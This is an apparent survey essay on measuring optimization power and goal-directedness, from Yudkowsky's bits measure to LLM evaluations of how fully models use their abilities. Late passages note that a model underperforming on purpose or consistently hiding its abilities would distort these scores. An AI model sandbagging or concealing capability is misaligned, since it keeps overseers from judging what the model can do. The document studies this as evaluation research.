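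They wanted the score to change smoothly when the probabilities or utilities change slightly. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every utility, should not change the score. An action that doesn't change expected utility should score zero, and an action with higher expected utility should always score higher. The sixth requirement is that scores should average, so if you toss a coin to choose between two actions, your score should be midway between theirs.

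They also had an informal seventh requirement, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't just be expected utility under another name.

They proved that the first six requirements allow nothing else. Because scores average, an action's score must be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. Those outcome scores form a utility function. Higher expected utility always means a higher score, so this new utility function must rank all gambles between outcomes exactly as the original does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit. The fourth requirement sets the zero at the baseline's expected utility, which leaves only the unit to choose.

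One permitted measure is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. A reader of the earlier post suggested measuring the gain in standard deviations of the baseline's utility, which is another choice of unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say a subtler unit might give an interesting measure, but they take the proof as fairly strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven requirements.

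Earlier attempts to include utility had faced the problem that its zero and unit are arbitrary. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), the AI researcher Alex Altair tentatively suggested measuring optimization by the rate at which expected utility grows, relative to its current size. By this measure, going from 10 to 20 is a gain of 100%. Adding 90 to every utility changes nobody's preferences, but the same improvement then goes from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%. Altair wondered whether utility might have a natural zero, at the point where a system has no resources left and can't do anything.

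Yudkowsky's measure meets the requirements on the zero, the unit and averaging, because it uses only the ranking of outcomes and takes an average. It fails the other three. For example, it can give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely at baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

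Whether that is a defect depends on whether optimization has anything to do with utilities, and Altair later came to think that it doesn't. An agent choosing between a 70% chance of something good and a 60% chance of something better needs to know how much better, but a process can move steadily up a ranking without making such a choice. On this view, the requirements belong to a theory of rational choice, and failing them is not a defect. That seems right about smoothness and the size of differences, but it is less convincing about the requirement that changing nothing should score zero.

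### Least disturbance

Avoiding the result requires dropping one of the six requirements. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping averaging. His proposal starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the baseline probabilities, for better or worse. It then defines the optimization in an action as the least disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high as the action's. If a robot tears up the carpet on its way to tidying the room, the damage to the carpet adds nothing to its optimization.

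MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x)), summed over every outcome x

Here p is the baseline and q is the altered set of probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two are the same and becomes large when q makes an outcome much less likely than p does.

The simplest case has one good outcome and one bad one, each with a baseline probability of 1/2. On Yudkowsky's measure the good outcome is worth 1 bit, because chance would do as well half the time. The bad outcome is worth 0 bits, because anything that happens is at least as good. If an action raises the probability of the good outcome to 3/4, it scores 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0, or 0.75 bits. An action that leaves the probabilities at 1/2 still scores 0.5 bits.

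On Garrabrant's measure, no smaller change would do as well as the one the first action made. The disturbance is ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), which is −0.29 + 0.5, or about 0.21 bits. An action that changes nothing scores zero.

| Probability of the good outcome after the action | Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | Gain in expected utility (good = 1, bad = 0) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
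| 1/4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 1/2 (no change) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | infinite |

In the top row, the action makes things worse but still scores positive on Yudkowsky's measure. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel extend Garrabrant's idea to harmful actions by taking the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back up to the baseline and counting it as negative.

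The bottom row shows a problem with Garrabrant's measure. When the good outcome is certain, the bad outcome has probability zero, and the formula divides by that probability. The result is infinite whenever a system makes the best outcome certain and the baseline didn't. So a robot that reliably turns one book the right way up gets the same infinite score as a robot that reliably finds the best of 1,024 arrangements. Yudkowsky's measure gives them 1 bit and 10 bits respectively. Swapping p and q in the divergence would remove the infinity in these examples and match Yudkowsky's figures when success is certain. It would give about 0.19 bits for the 3/4 case.

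The table also shows that giving up averaging allows a random choice between two actions to score far below the average of their separate scores. Tossing a coin to decide between changing nothing and guaranteeing the good outcome raises that outcome's probability to 3/4, which scores 0.21 bits. The separate scores are zero and infinity, so their average would be infinite.

Garrabrant's formula is also harder to apply, because it can't score a single outcome, only the probabilities that an action produces, and the owner can't see these by looking at the shelf. Yudkowsky's formula can score the arrangement the owner finds there. Someone who prefers to measure results because they are easy to observe therefore has reason to keep Yudkowsky's formula, even though it assigns half a bit to doing nothing.

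### A taco in the desert

Both measures score a system together with its surroundings. A commenter on *Optimization* found this odd, because it seems to imply that amputating a man's limbs makes him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it makes him less powerful, and that intelligence is a different thing. Another commenter imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, running identical software, where only one has enough energy nearby to get itself out. This example raises the question of whether the energy is part of the optimizer.

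A reply in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) assigns the score to the whole package of program, hardware and available power. On this view, the computers on the moon are two different systems and can have different scores. But a program then has no optimization power of its own, so we can't say which of two programs is the stronger optimizer without specifying what each will run on and where.

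Altair's post asked what "in the absence of" an optimizer means. It could mean that the optimizer's matter has vanished, that it is there but inactive, or that it never existed. To separate the optimizer from its surroundings, a commenter proposed replacing its output with random noise. Every possible signal would be equally likely, whether sent down an AI's network cable or a person's spinal cord. Random signals wouldn't raise a paralysed person's arm either, so this comparison doesn't count the paralysis against them. The commenter wanted the same for a man in a prison cell, since having less freedom doesn't make him less intelligent.

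Altair wasn't persuaded, because natural selection and car factories have no obvious output cable and there is no clear reason to treat all signals as equally likely. Random output can also be much worse than none, since a car with random signals going to its controls jerks around and hits things, while a car without a driver stays still. If the baseline consists of crashes, a driver can earn bits by staying parked. Another commenter noticed that, under the proposal, paralysis from damage to the nerves of the arm wouldn't lower a person's score, but paralysis from brain damage might.

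A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a related worry about ignoring how hard an outcome is to achieve. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but if we count every conceivable state of the world equally, it counts as the same number of bits in both places. If the baseline reflects where the person is, getting one in the desert counts as more bits, because tacos rarely turn up there. That is an improvement, but the commenter thought that most of the effort in measuring the difficulty would go into working out how likely a taco is by default.

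I think this is true but matters much more in some cases than in others. We can leave a room without its robot for a hundred days and see how often it ends up tidy, but we can't rerun the twentieth century without the chemical industry.

### Easy problems with high scores

Shane Legg, who helped devise the universal intelligence measure, objected that a small target may be easy to hit. If every step towards the target brings a noticeable improvement, a simple program can find it, however large the space. Another commenter gave the example of finding the point closest to zero in a space with any number of dimensions. Each extra dimension adds possibilities, and so adds bits, but the answer is always to set every coordinate to zero.

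A commenter called Toby compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all neighbouring digits must match. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, even though a few lines of code can produce either string. In the second, the digits must make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. This task is much harder, but success counts as fewer bits because vastly more strings qualify.

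Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see the rule immediately. It would be the harder of the two for a system that could only submit random strings and be told "yes" or "no". A reader answered that this changes the problem, and that the uniform string would be much easier again if the tester said how close each attempt came. So difficulty depends on what feedback is available and on who is searching, but the number of bits doesn't reflect either.

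Yudkowsky was prepared to accept that. He distinguished between how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. Deep Blue's programmers worked hard once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but the machine still steered the board towards a win in each game. How far it moves the outcome doesn't depend on how easy winning is for its programmers.

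Legg thought that only a strong believer in "no free lunch" theorems could ignore the difference between easy and hard spaces. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another. Ignoring which problems have helpful slopes would make sense if a system were equally likely to face any possible problem. But the problems people set are far from an even sample of all possible problems, and many have slopes that a simple program can follow. Yudkowsky introduced the measure to "quantify the power of a mind", and Legg's objection succeeds against that use, but it doesn't show that the bits are wrong as a record of how far an outcome moved.

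The word "power" is also misleading, because it suggests something a system carries from one problem to the next, while the measure gives a separate score for each problem. One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared a program that subtracts with one that finds values that make a complicated logical formula true. No one knows a method that does the second job quickly in every case, and finding one would transform computer science. Yet if we choose the two problems so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, both programs get the same score.

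The mismatch can also go the other way. Imagine an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around the sun to collect energy for checking that the coin is really gone. Since the coin already had a 50% chance of not landing heads, the AI scores only 1 bit. The measure counts movement up the AI's own ranking, which depends only on whether the coin lands heads, so changes to the rest of the solar system don't affect the score.

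Suppose, finally, that you can press one of two buttons. One brings about the best possible world, as you judge it, and the other gives you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first earns vastly more bits. The number again depends on the baseline. If we compare your choice with what happens when nobody presses anything, you get the full amount. If we compare it with pressing one of the two buttons at random, you get 1 bit, which is reasonable for choosing correctly between two buttons, and the rest of the credit goes to whoever built them.

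### Rich fools

Hanson also objected that wealth and power let people bring about unlikely things. A later commenter gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein could, without muscle or social status, because he can think of an action that wouldn't occur to Einstein, yet nobody would call him the more intelligent of the two. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* similarly argues that political power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together than from brilliant scheming.

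Yudkowsky tried to fix this by dividing the bits by the resources used. Hanson replied that this made little sense and proposed using the *production function* from economics, which describes how output depends on each of several inputs. One could then ask how much output rises when a particular input increases.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admits that dividing optimization by the resources used is "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal. But an 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one, so the second mind has probably done something much cleverer. Yudkowsky suggests that we may have to settle for comparing systems that use the same resources. He expects that human engineers would produce far better designs than natural selection if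 they had the same 3.85 billion years and as many experiments. That is a reason to rank them higher, even if we have no single number to rank them by.

He didn't think production functions would solve the problem, because they need a way to value different inputs. Economists can use market prices, but somebody in the market has to work out what things are worth, and that takes intelligence. Inside a single mind there may be no prices. If a system would give up a lot of memory for a little more processing speed, an observer can't tell whether speed is really that valuable or the system is just bad at using memory.

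Someone who cares only about results can accept Hanson's point and keep most of their view. Money changes outcomes just as cleverness does, and a neighbour whose house is about to be replaced by a car park has no reason to care which of them was responsible. But accepting his point does mean giving up the idea that the same score measures intelligence.

### Scoring a policy instead of an outcome

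In 2020 the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a definition that applies much the same arithmetic to a whole policy. Every policy is the best one for some goal, given some beliefs about the environment, so meeting that condition doesn't distinguish goal-directed policies from others. For example, a program that types the letter Q forever is the best program for a goal that rewards typing Q forever and nothing else.

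Kosoy therefore charges for complexity. Choose a utility function U and a *prior* ζ, which assigns probabilities to the environments the policy might face. Find all the policies that would do at least as well as the one in question, on average over those environments, and take the least complex. Then subtract the complexity of the goal and the beliefs:

g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ)

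The last term, again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen beliefs depart from a standard prior, ζ₀, that favours simple environments. The policy's *goal-directed intelligence* is the largest g that any choice of goal and beliefs can give it. If the simplest policy that does as well has a complexity of 500 bits, the goal has 60 and the beliefs have 40, the policy's intelligence is at least 500 − 60 − 40 = 400 bits.

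If a goal is contrived to reward exactly what a policy does, it has to contain a description of that policy. The complexities of the goal and the policy then roughly cancel, so g is close to zero.

In one version, C also includes the computing needed to run the policy and to work it out in advance. C counts the logarithm of the computing time, so a brute-force search through every string of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program. Including computing time penalizes exhaustive search, which critics of Yudkowsky's measure said would get the maximum score.

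The link with Yudkowsky's measure appears if we hold the goal and the beliefs fixed, treat the policy as the "outcome", and use a random policy as the baseline, with each extra bit of complexity halving a policy's probability. The chance of drawing a policy at least as good as the original then depends mostly on the simplest such policy, and −log₂ of that chance is roughly that policy's complexity.

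Scoring policies instead of outcomes resolves several of the awkward cases. Pressing the better of two buttons and printing ten million zeros are both very simple policies, so they score close to zero, however good the result. The village idiot's policy is hardly more complicated than the password.

The change also restores much of the capacity view. A policy covers inputs that may never arrive, so a chess program can have a high score before anyone has run it. In this respect Kosoy's measure is closer to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence than to a record of results, but it depends less on the arbitrary choice of a programming language for measuring complexity. Changing the language shifts Kosoy's score by no more than a fixed amount, whereas it can change Legg and Hutter's scores radically. In some languages, the theoretical agent AIXI repeats the same action forever because it expects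 any other action to lead to an inescapable hell.

But Kosoy still scores the policy a system follows, so a program that works out its best moves and then discards them does no better on Kosoy's measure than on Legg and Hutter's.

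## The view that capacity and its use are two quantities

A program that finds the best moves but discards them behaves just like one that can't find them, so scoring behaviour alone doesn't distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires a second number for how much of its ability a system uses.

Everitt and colleagues calculate this number for large language models as a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (return at full use − random return)

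The *return* is the average total reward a policy gets on a task. The random return is the return of a policy that chooses at random, and the return at full use is the return of the best policy within the model's capabilities. A model scores 1 if it uses its full capabilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. Because the top of the scale depends on each model's own capacity, a weak model can score 1 on a task it does badly.

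### A tower of two blocks

For example, a model might be asked to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 9, 8 and 5.5 cm high. The possible towers are 17, 14.5 and 13.5 cm high, so picking a pair at random gives 15 cm on average. If the model can measure blocks well enough to find the best pair every time, its return at full use is 17 cm. If in practice it builds the 17 cm tower in six runs out of ten and the 14.5 cm tower in the other four, it averages 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5.

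If the model refuses to build anything and the evaluator records that as a tower of 0 cm, the score is (0 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or −7.5.

Everitt and colleagues describe negative scores as worse than random, or "anti-goal-directedness". That description suits a model that keeps choosing the two shortest blocks. To do so reliably, it has to use its ability to measure the blocks to pursue the opposite goal. *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about a simulated business in which random decisions score about 0.5. To score 0, a model would have to work at making the worst possible choices, which would make it goal-directed.

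But a model that always built the shortest tower would score only −0.75. The refusal scores ten times as far below zero, although it takes no skill. Its score is that low because the evaluator chose to count a missing tower as 0 cm, instead of leaving the run out, and because of the baseline the evaluator chose. Everitt and colleagues define the baseline as a policy that picks its *actions* at random, but their simulation of this task picks two *blocks* at random and assumes that the tower gets built. A policy that issued random commands would often build nothing. If it averaged 3 cm, refusing would score about −0.2, and the model that averaged 16 cm would score 0.93 instead of 0.5. So a negative score is a sign that something other than the stated goal is determining the result, such as a refusal, a misunderstanding or a contrary aim, but we can't tell which from its size.

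The ratio also depends on the scale used to measure the return. The lazy robot that left a bookshelf in the 256th-best of 1,024 arrangements has a ratio of about 0.5 if the return is the arrangement's place in the ranking, because a random arrangement comes about 512th on average. If the return is bits of optimization, the ratio is only 0.07, because a random arrangement scores 1.44 bits on average, the lazy robot scores 2 and full use scores 10. Switching from places to bits changes the ratio, unlike switching from centimetres to inches, because one bit covers hundreds of places near the bottom of the ranking but only one at the top.

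### Estimating full use

The actual return is easy to observe, but nobody can observe the return at full use if the model never fully uses its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate the return at full use by splitting a task into subtasks, testing the model on each one separately, and calculating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as it did in those tests.

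They tested this in a text-based world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the *information gathering* task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three, four or five blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the typical error, so measuring repeatedly helps the model choose the two tallest blocks.

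The subtask is to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record the model's errors on it and feed them into a simulation. The simulation takes the true heights from a real run, adds a recorded error to each, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and adds up their true heights. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the return at full use. With blocks of 9, 8 and 5.5 cm, a model whose estimates were always within a centimetre would always find the best pair, so its return at full use would be 17 cm. A less accurate model would sometimes rank the 5.5 cm block above the 8 cm one, so its return would be lower.

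In the *cognitive effort* task, the model knows the blocks' heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. There are 15 ways to do this with five blocks, and the number roughly doubles with each extra block. The subtasks are listing possible arrangements, working out how tall the towers would be, and picking the best arrangement from a list. If a model listed ten arrangements when that was all it was asked to do, the simulation gives it ten random ones to choose from, then adds the kinds of mistakes the model made in the other two subtasks.

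In the *plan and execute* task, the model builds the two towers move by move. On average, one move in five is replaced by a random one, and a fifth of the environment's replies include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Another subtask tests whether the model can build towers as instructed. The *combined* task adds measuring back in, so the model must find the heights, make a plan and carry it out.

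### What the models left unused

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask 30 times at each number of blocks. Newer models have superseded all eight, so the scores are useful for assessing the method, not current AI.

Most of the models failed to use their abilities fully on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short in information gathering and the combined task. Several models made full use of their abilities in the cognitive effort task, which only required them to think and answer.

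The plan and execute task separates capacity from use most clearly. No model did it perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were better at building towers to order, with almost perfect results, but they did no better than the others when they also had to plan, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

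The models fell short of their capacity mostly in measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times in the larger tasks than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements. It went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best available.

The shortfall might instead arise because larger tasks involve more text, and language models get worse as the text they are given gets longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length can't explain most of the shortfall, although it may explain some of it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

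The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two other tests gave similar orders, with exceptions among the Gemini models. One counted how many readings a model took before settling on an estimate of a height. The other recorded how far a model got if it tried again after the 15-block tower it was building collapsed. This agreement is some evidence that the ratio reflects a lasting trait of a model rather than a quirk of one task, but every test involved blocks.

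When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the information gathering task, it built somewhat taller towers, especially with five blocks. When they told it that its answer didn't matter, it built shorter ones. Even with encouragement, its towers stayed well below the height that the simulation predicted for full use of its capacity. This suggests that a firm instruction may not be enough to bring out a model's best performance.

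In a comment on the work, *GDM paper*, a reader puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test is nearly saturated. It can't show whether a later model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7, which already scores near the maximum. The reader thinks the ratio is more promising as a check on other tests. If a model that normally uses its abilities suddenly scores low, the evaluators may have prompted it badly, or it may be underperforming on purpose.

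Everitt and colleagues list several limits of their study. The method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, and the model has to see how the parts fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. In three of the four tasks, they had to nudge the models to consider that their first idea might not be the best. They used one simple environment, and would ideally use hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields. They also gave the models no extra software to help them plan, and left out "thinking" models, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

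### How well a goal predicts a mouse

Goal-directedness can also mean how well a goal explains what a system does, regardless of what the system is capable of. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Everitt, who proposed the ratio a year later, also worked on this measure.

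Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To find out how well the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese predicts this, they consider every possible level of success and, for each, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it achieves it. In this example, each such behaviour means going towards the cheese with a fixed probability, and a probability of 80% predicts the mouse best.

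They then score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the score of a coin toss. In bits, the prediction scores 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or −0.72, and a coin toss scores −1. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make it 0.19.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two directions.

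A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets a high score, because "it wants to avoid the cheese" predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than random, but they leave this out for simplicity.

Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind mix goal-directedness with capability. Suppose two mice each reach the cheese 80% of the time. One has a perfect sense of smell but wanders off in one run out of five. The other always follows its nose, but its nose is wrong in one run out of five. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, both mice average 0.6, and a random mouse averages 0. The first mouse would average 1 if it made full use of its sense of smell, so its ratio of actual to possible gain over random is 0.6. The second already makes full use of its sense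 of smell, so its ratio is 1.

| Mouse | Maximum entropy measure (bits) | Ratio of actual to full use |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect nose, always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect nose, goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| Follows a nose that is right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 1 |
| Moves at random despite a perfect nose | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect nose, always runs from the cheese | 1 | −1 |

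An observer who records only where the cheese is and where the mouse goes can't tell the second mouse from the third. Someone who knew what information the third mouse got from its nose could add that to the model and credit the mouse with its full bit. But the observer would first have to learn about the nose, which means estimating the mouse's capacity separately.

The two measures also differ when a task gets easier. MacDermott and colleagues tested theirs on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to several, the best possible policy's score fell, because reaching the goal was weaker evidence that the policy was aiming at it. The ratio for that policy would be 1 whatever the size of the goal.

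The interim report counts competence as part of goal-directedness because a model that can't achieve a harmful goal is less dangerous than one that can. Combining capability and goals in a single number is reasonable for judging a system as it stands, but it is less helpful for predicting what will happen if somebody improves the system's abilities and leaves its tendencies alone, or the reverse.

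### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

Under the ratio, a model can use too little of its capacity but never too much. Many tendencies, such as willingness to take risks, can be either too weak or too strong. Suppose an AI system can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best if the aim is to make as much money as possible. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, though both may be perfectly able to calculate the averages.

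Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call a systematic tendency of this kind a *propensity*. They adapted the standard statistical model of exams, in which a student's chance of answering a question rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. In their version the curve rises and then falls again:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

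Here θ is the strength of the system's propensity, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question. The first σ is close to 0 when the propensity is far too weak, and the second when it is far too strong. The number *a* sets how steep the two slopes are, and A scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the range. The chance of success is about half at either limit. If *u* is infinite, the propensity can never be too strong, and the formula becomes the ordinary model of ability.

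For the choice between $10, $30 and $500, the suitable range of risk aversion might run from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, which the researchers steepen for narrower ranges, a system with risk aversion of −1 is certain to choose well, one at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and one at 3 does so 4% of the time. The range depends on what is at stake. A system that likes red things will choose wrongly between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101, but it would need a much stronger preference to turn down a blue pot with $200.

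To measure a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have a language model read each question and judge the range that suits it, using written guidelines. They then find the value of θ that best fits a system's successes and failures. They use easy questions so that a wrong answer is likely to reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues also need to separate ability from its use. They use simple subtasks to find out what a model can do, so that they can tell when it isn't using that ability.

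The researchers tested twelve models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They used prompts to push each model in either direction, in steps from −3 to +3. For most models and propensities, the measured value followed the prompts closely, which suggests the method detects something real. But one Nvidia model hardly became more or less introverted, whichever prompt it was given, and Llama 3.2 strongly favoured risk without any prompt.

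If capacity and propensity are separate quantities, knowing both should make it easier to predict which questions a model gets right. The researchers took 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model inclined to answer anyway would get those wrong. They trained a program to predict each model's successes, first from the abilities each question required and then from the suitable ranges of propensity as well. They scored the predictions by how often the program rated a randomly chosen success as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

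Adding propensities usually raised this score by 0.02 or 0.03. For models prompted to be neutral, for example, the average rose from 0.673 to 0.689 when the program also used information about ultracrepidarianism. The researchers then tried six existing collections of questions not designed with propensities in mind. When they tested the program on a collection left out of its training, the gain averaged 0.019, and the score improved for ten of the twelve models. When the training included questions from the same collections, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from chance.

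Those are small improvements, and they come from question-and-answer tests, where ability probably matters most. A tendency to cut corners or take risks can affect the result more when a system works for hours on its own. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more there, but they haven't tested this.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides guidelines and 8,376 questions for measuring 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power, conscientiousness and Machiavellianism. In one question on cooperativeness, an AI system chooses between sharing a computing cluster, which takes an hour, and working alone, which takes five hours and misses a client's deadline.

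The battery has not yet produced any measurements of AI systems. One language model wrote each question to suit a particular range of a propensity, and a second model judged the range without seeing the intended one. The second model matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%. For psychopathy, it matched exactly on only 6%. Romero and colleagues say there is no ground truth about the right ranges, so these figures show how consistently two models apply the guidelines, not whether the questions measure altruism or psychopathy. Each question also tests only for too much of a propensity or only for too little, so an evaluator needs a mixture of both kinds.

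### Where the capacity and the goal come from

The main weakness of the ratio is that it can't be calculated from a model's behaviour on the task alone. Calculating it also requires an independent estimate of the model's capacity and knowledge of the goal.

Everitt and colleagues estimate capacity from the subtasks, which assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. They found the expected drop in performance, but a model that is equally careless everywhere would show no drop. Suppose the model that averaged 16 cm had measured just as carelessly in the subtask, so that its simulated return at full use was 16 cm instead of 17. Its goal-directedness would rise from 0.5 to a perfect 1. A model that consistently hid its abilities would get the same result. So would the program that discards its answers, if it also discarded them in the subtasks and its lucky guesses were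 equally common in the subtasks and the full task.

The evaluator can also underestimate the model's capacity. A score above 1 means this has happened, since full use would score exactly 1. The ratio is unstable when full use is barely better than chance, because it divides by the difference between them. If there is no difference, the ratio is undefined. A stone's ratio, for example, is zero divided by zero, because nothing the stone does affects whether it gets any cheese.

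Looking inside a model can reveal more about its capacity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal workings anyone can examine, navigated grids with walls. A wrong turn might mean that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, or that it had misread the grid. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small program that reads information from the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The probe reconstructed a rough map of the grid as the model represented it, with about 70% of the squares correct.

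On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many of the model's mistakes may have come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. By the ratio's definition, a model that makes the best move on a bad map is using its full capacity. Some of the moves would have fitted the map by luck, though, since there are only four directions and often two are equally good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which the researchers attribute to the map's blurriness. Altering the model's internal numbers changed its behaviour only when the researchers altered every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the model uses the map their probe found to choose its moves.

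The same study shows why the evaluator's choice of goal matters. In some grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. If so, a measure of how well it pursued the stated goal would treat its moves towards the key as undirected, even though it was pursuing the key.

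Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that problems like this have no general solution. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal could be that particular piece, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The behaviour observed so far may fit all the candidate goals equally well, and another detail can always be added to a goal. With two mice the problem is harder, because the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a particular model of goals fits a system, not a property the system has on its own.

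They don't expect looking inside a system to help much either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that the same goal can be stored in so many ways that it leaves no recognisable trace. The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion by itself. It is meant to challenge the approach in Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which looked at the activity inside a language model and not at its raw weights. Xu and Rivera's classifier could tell whether a model's training had scored every word or only a few, even on maths problems it hadn't seen before. But they only assume that this difference has to do with goal-directedness, by analogy with agents that rarely get rewards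 and so have to plan ahead.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that separating capability from willingness, as Everitt and colleagues do, could deal with some of their puzzles, including the one about a stone that craves cheese. The question of which goal to measure is harder to avoid. In the blocks experiments, the goal was the one in the prompt, so the score is objective in the limited sense that anyone using the same prompt, baseline and estimate of capacity would calculate the same ratio. But Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and moved on, which was a poor way to build two equal towers but may have been a good way to build two fairly equal towers quickly.

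## How to score an idle system

The robot that arranges a shelf of ten books might not touch a book all day for any of four reasons. It may be *switched off*. It may be *waiting*, having found the shelf perfect in the morning and stopped until the next morning's check. It may be *standing by*, watching a perfect shelf and ready to put back any book that moves. Or it may be *declining* to tidy a messy shelf, though it is able to, because its policy is to leave the books alone.

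People who treat intelligence as a capacity give the robot 10 bits whether it is waiting, standing by or declining, because its abilities are the same in each case. They may disagree about the switched-off robot, depending on whether they think pressing the switch triggers an ability or creates one.

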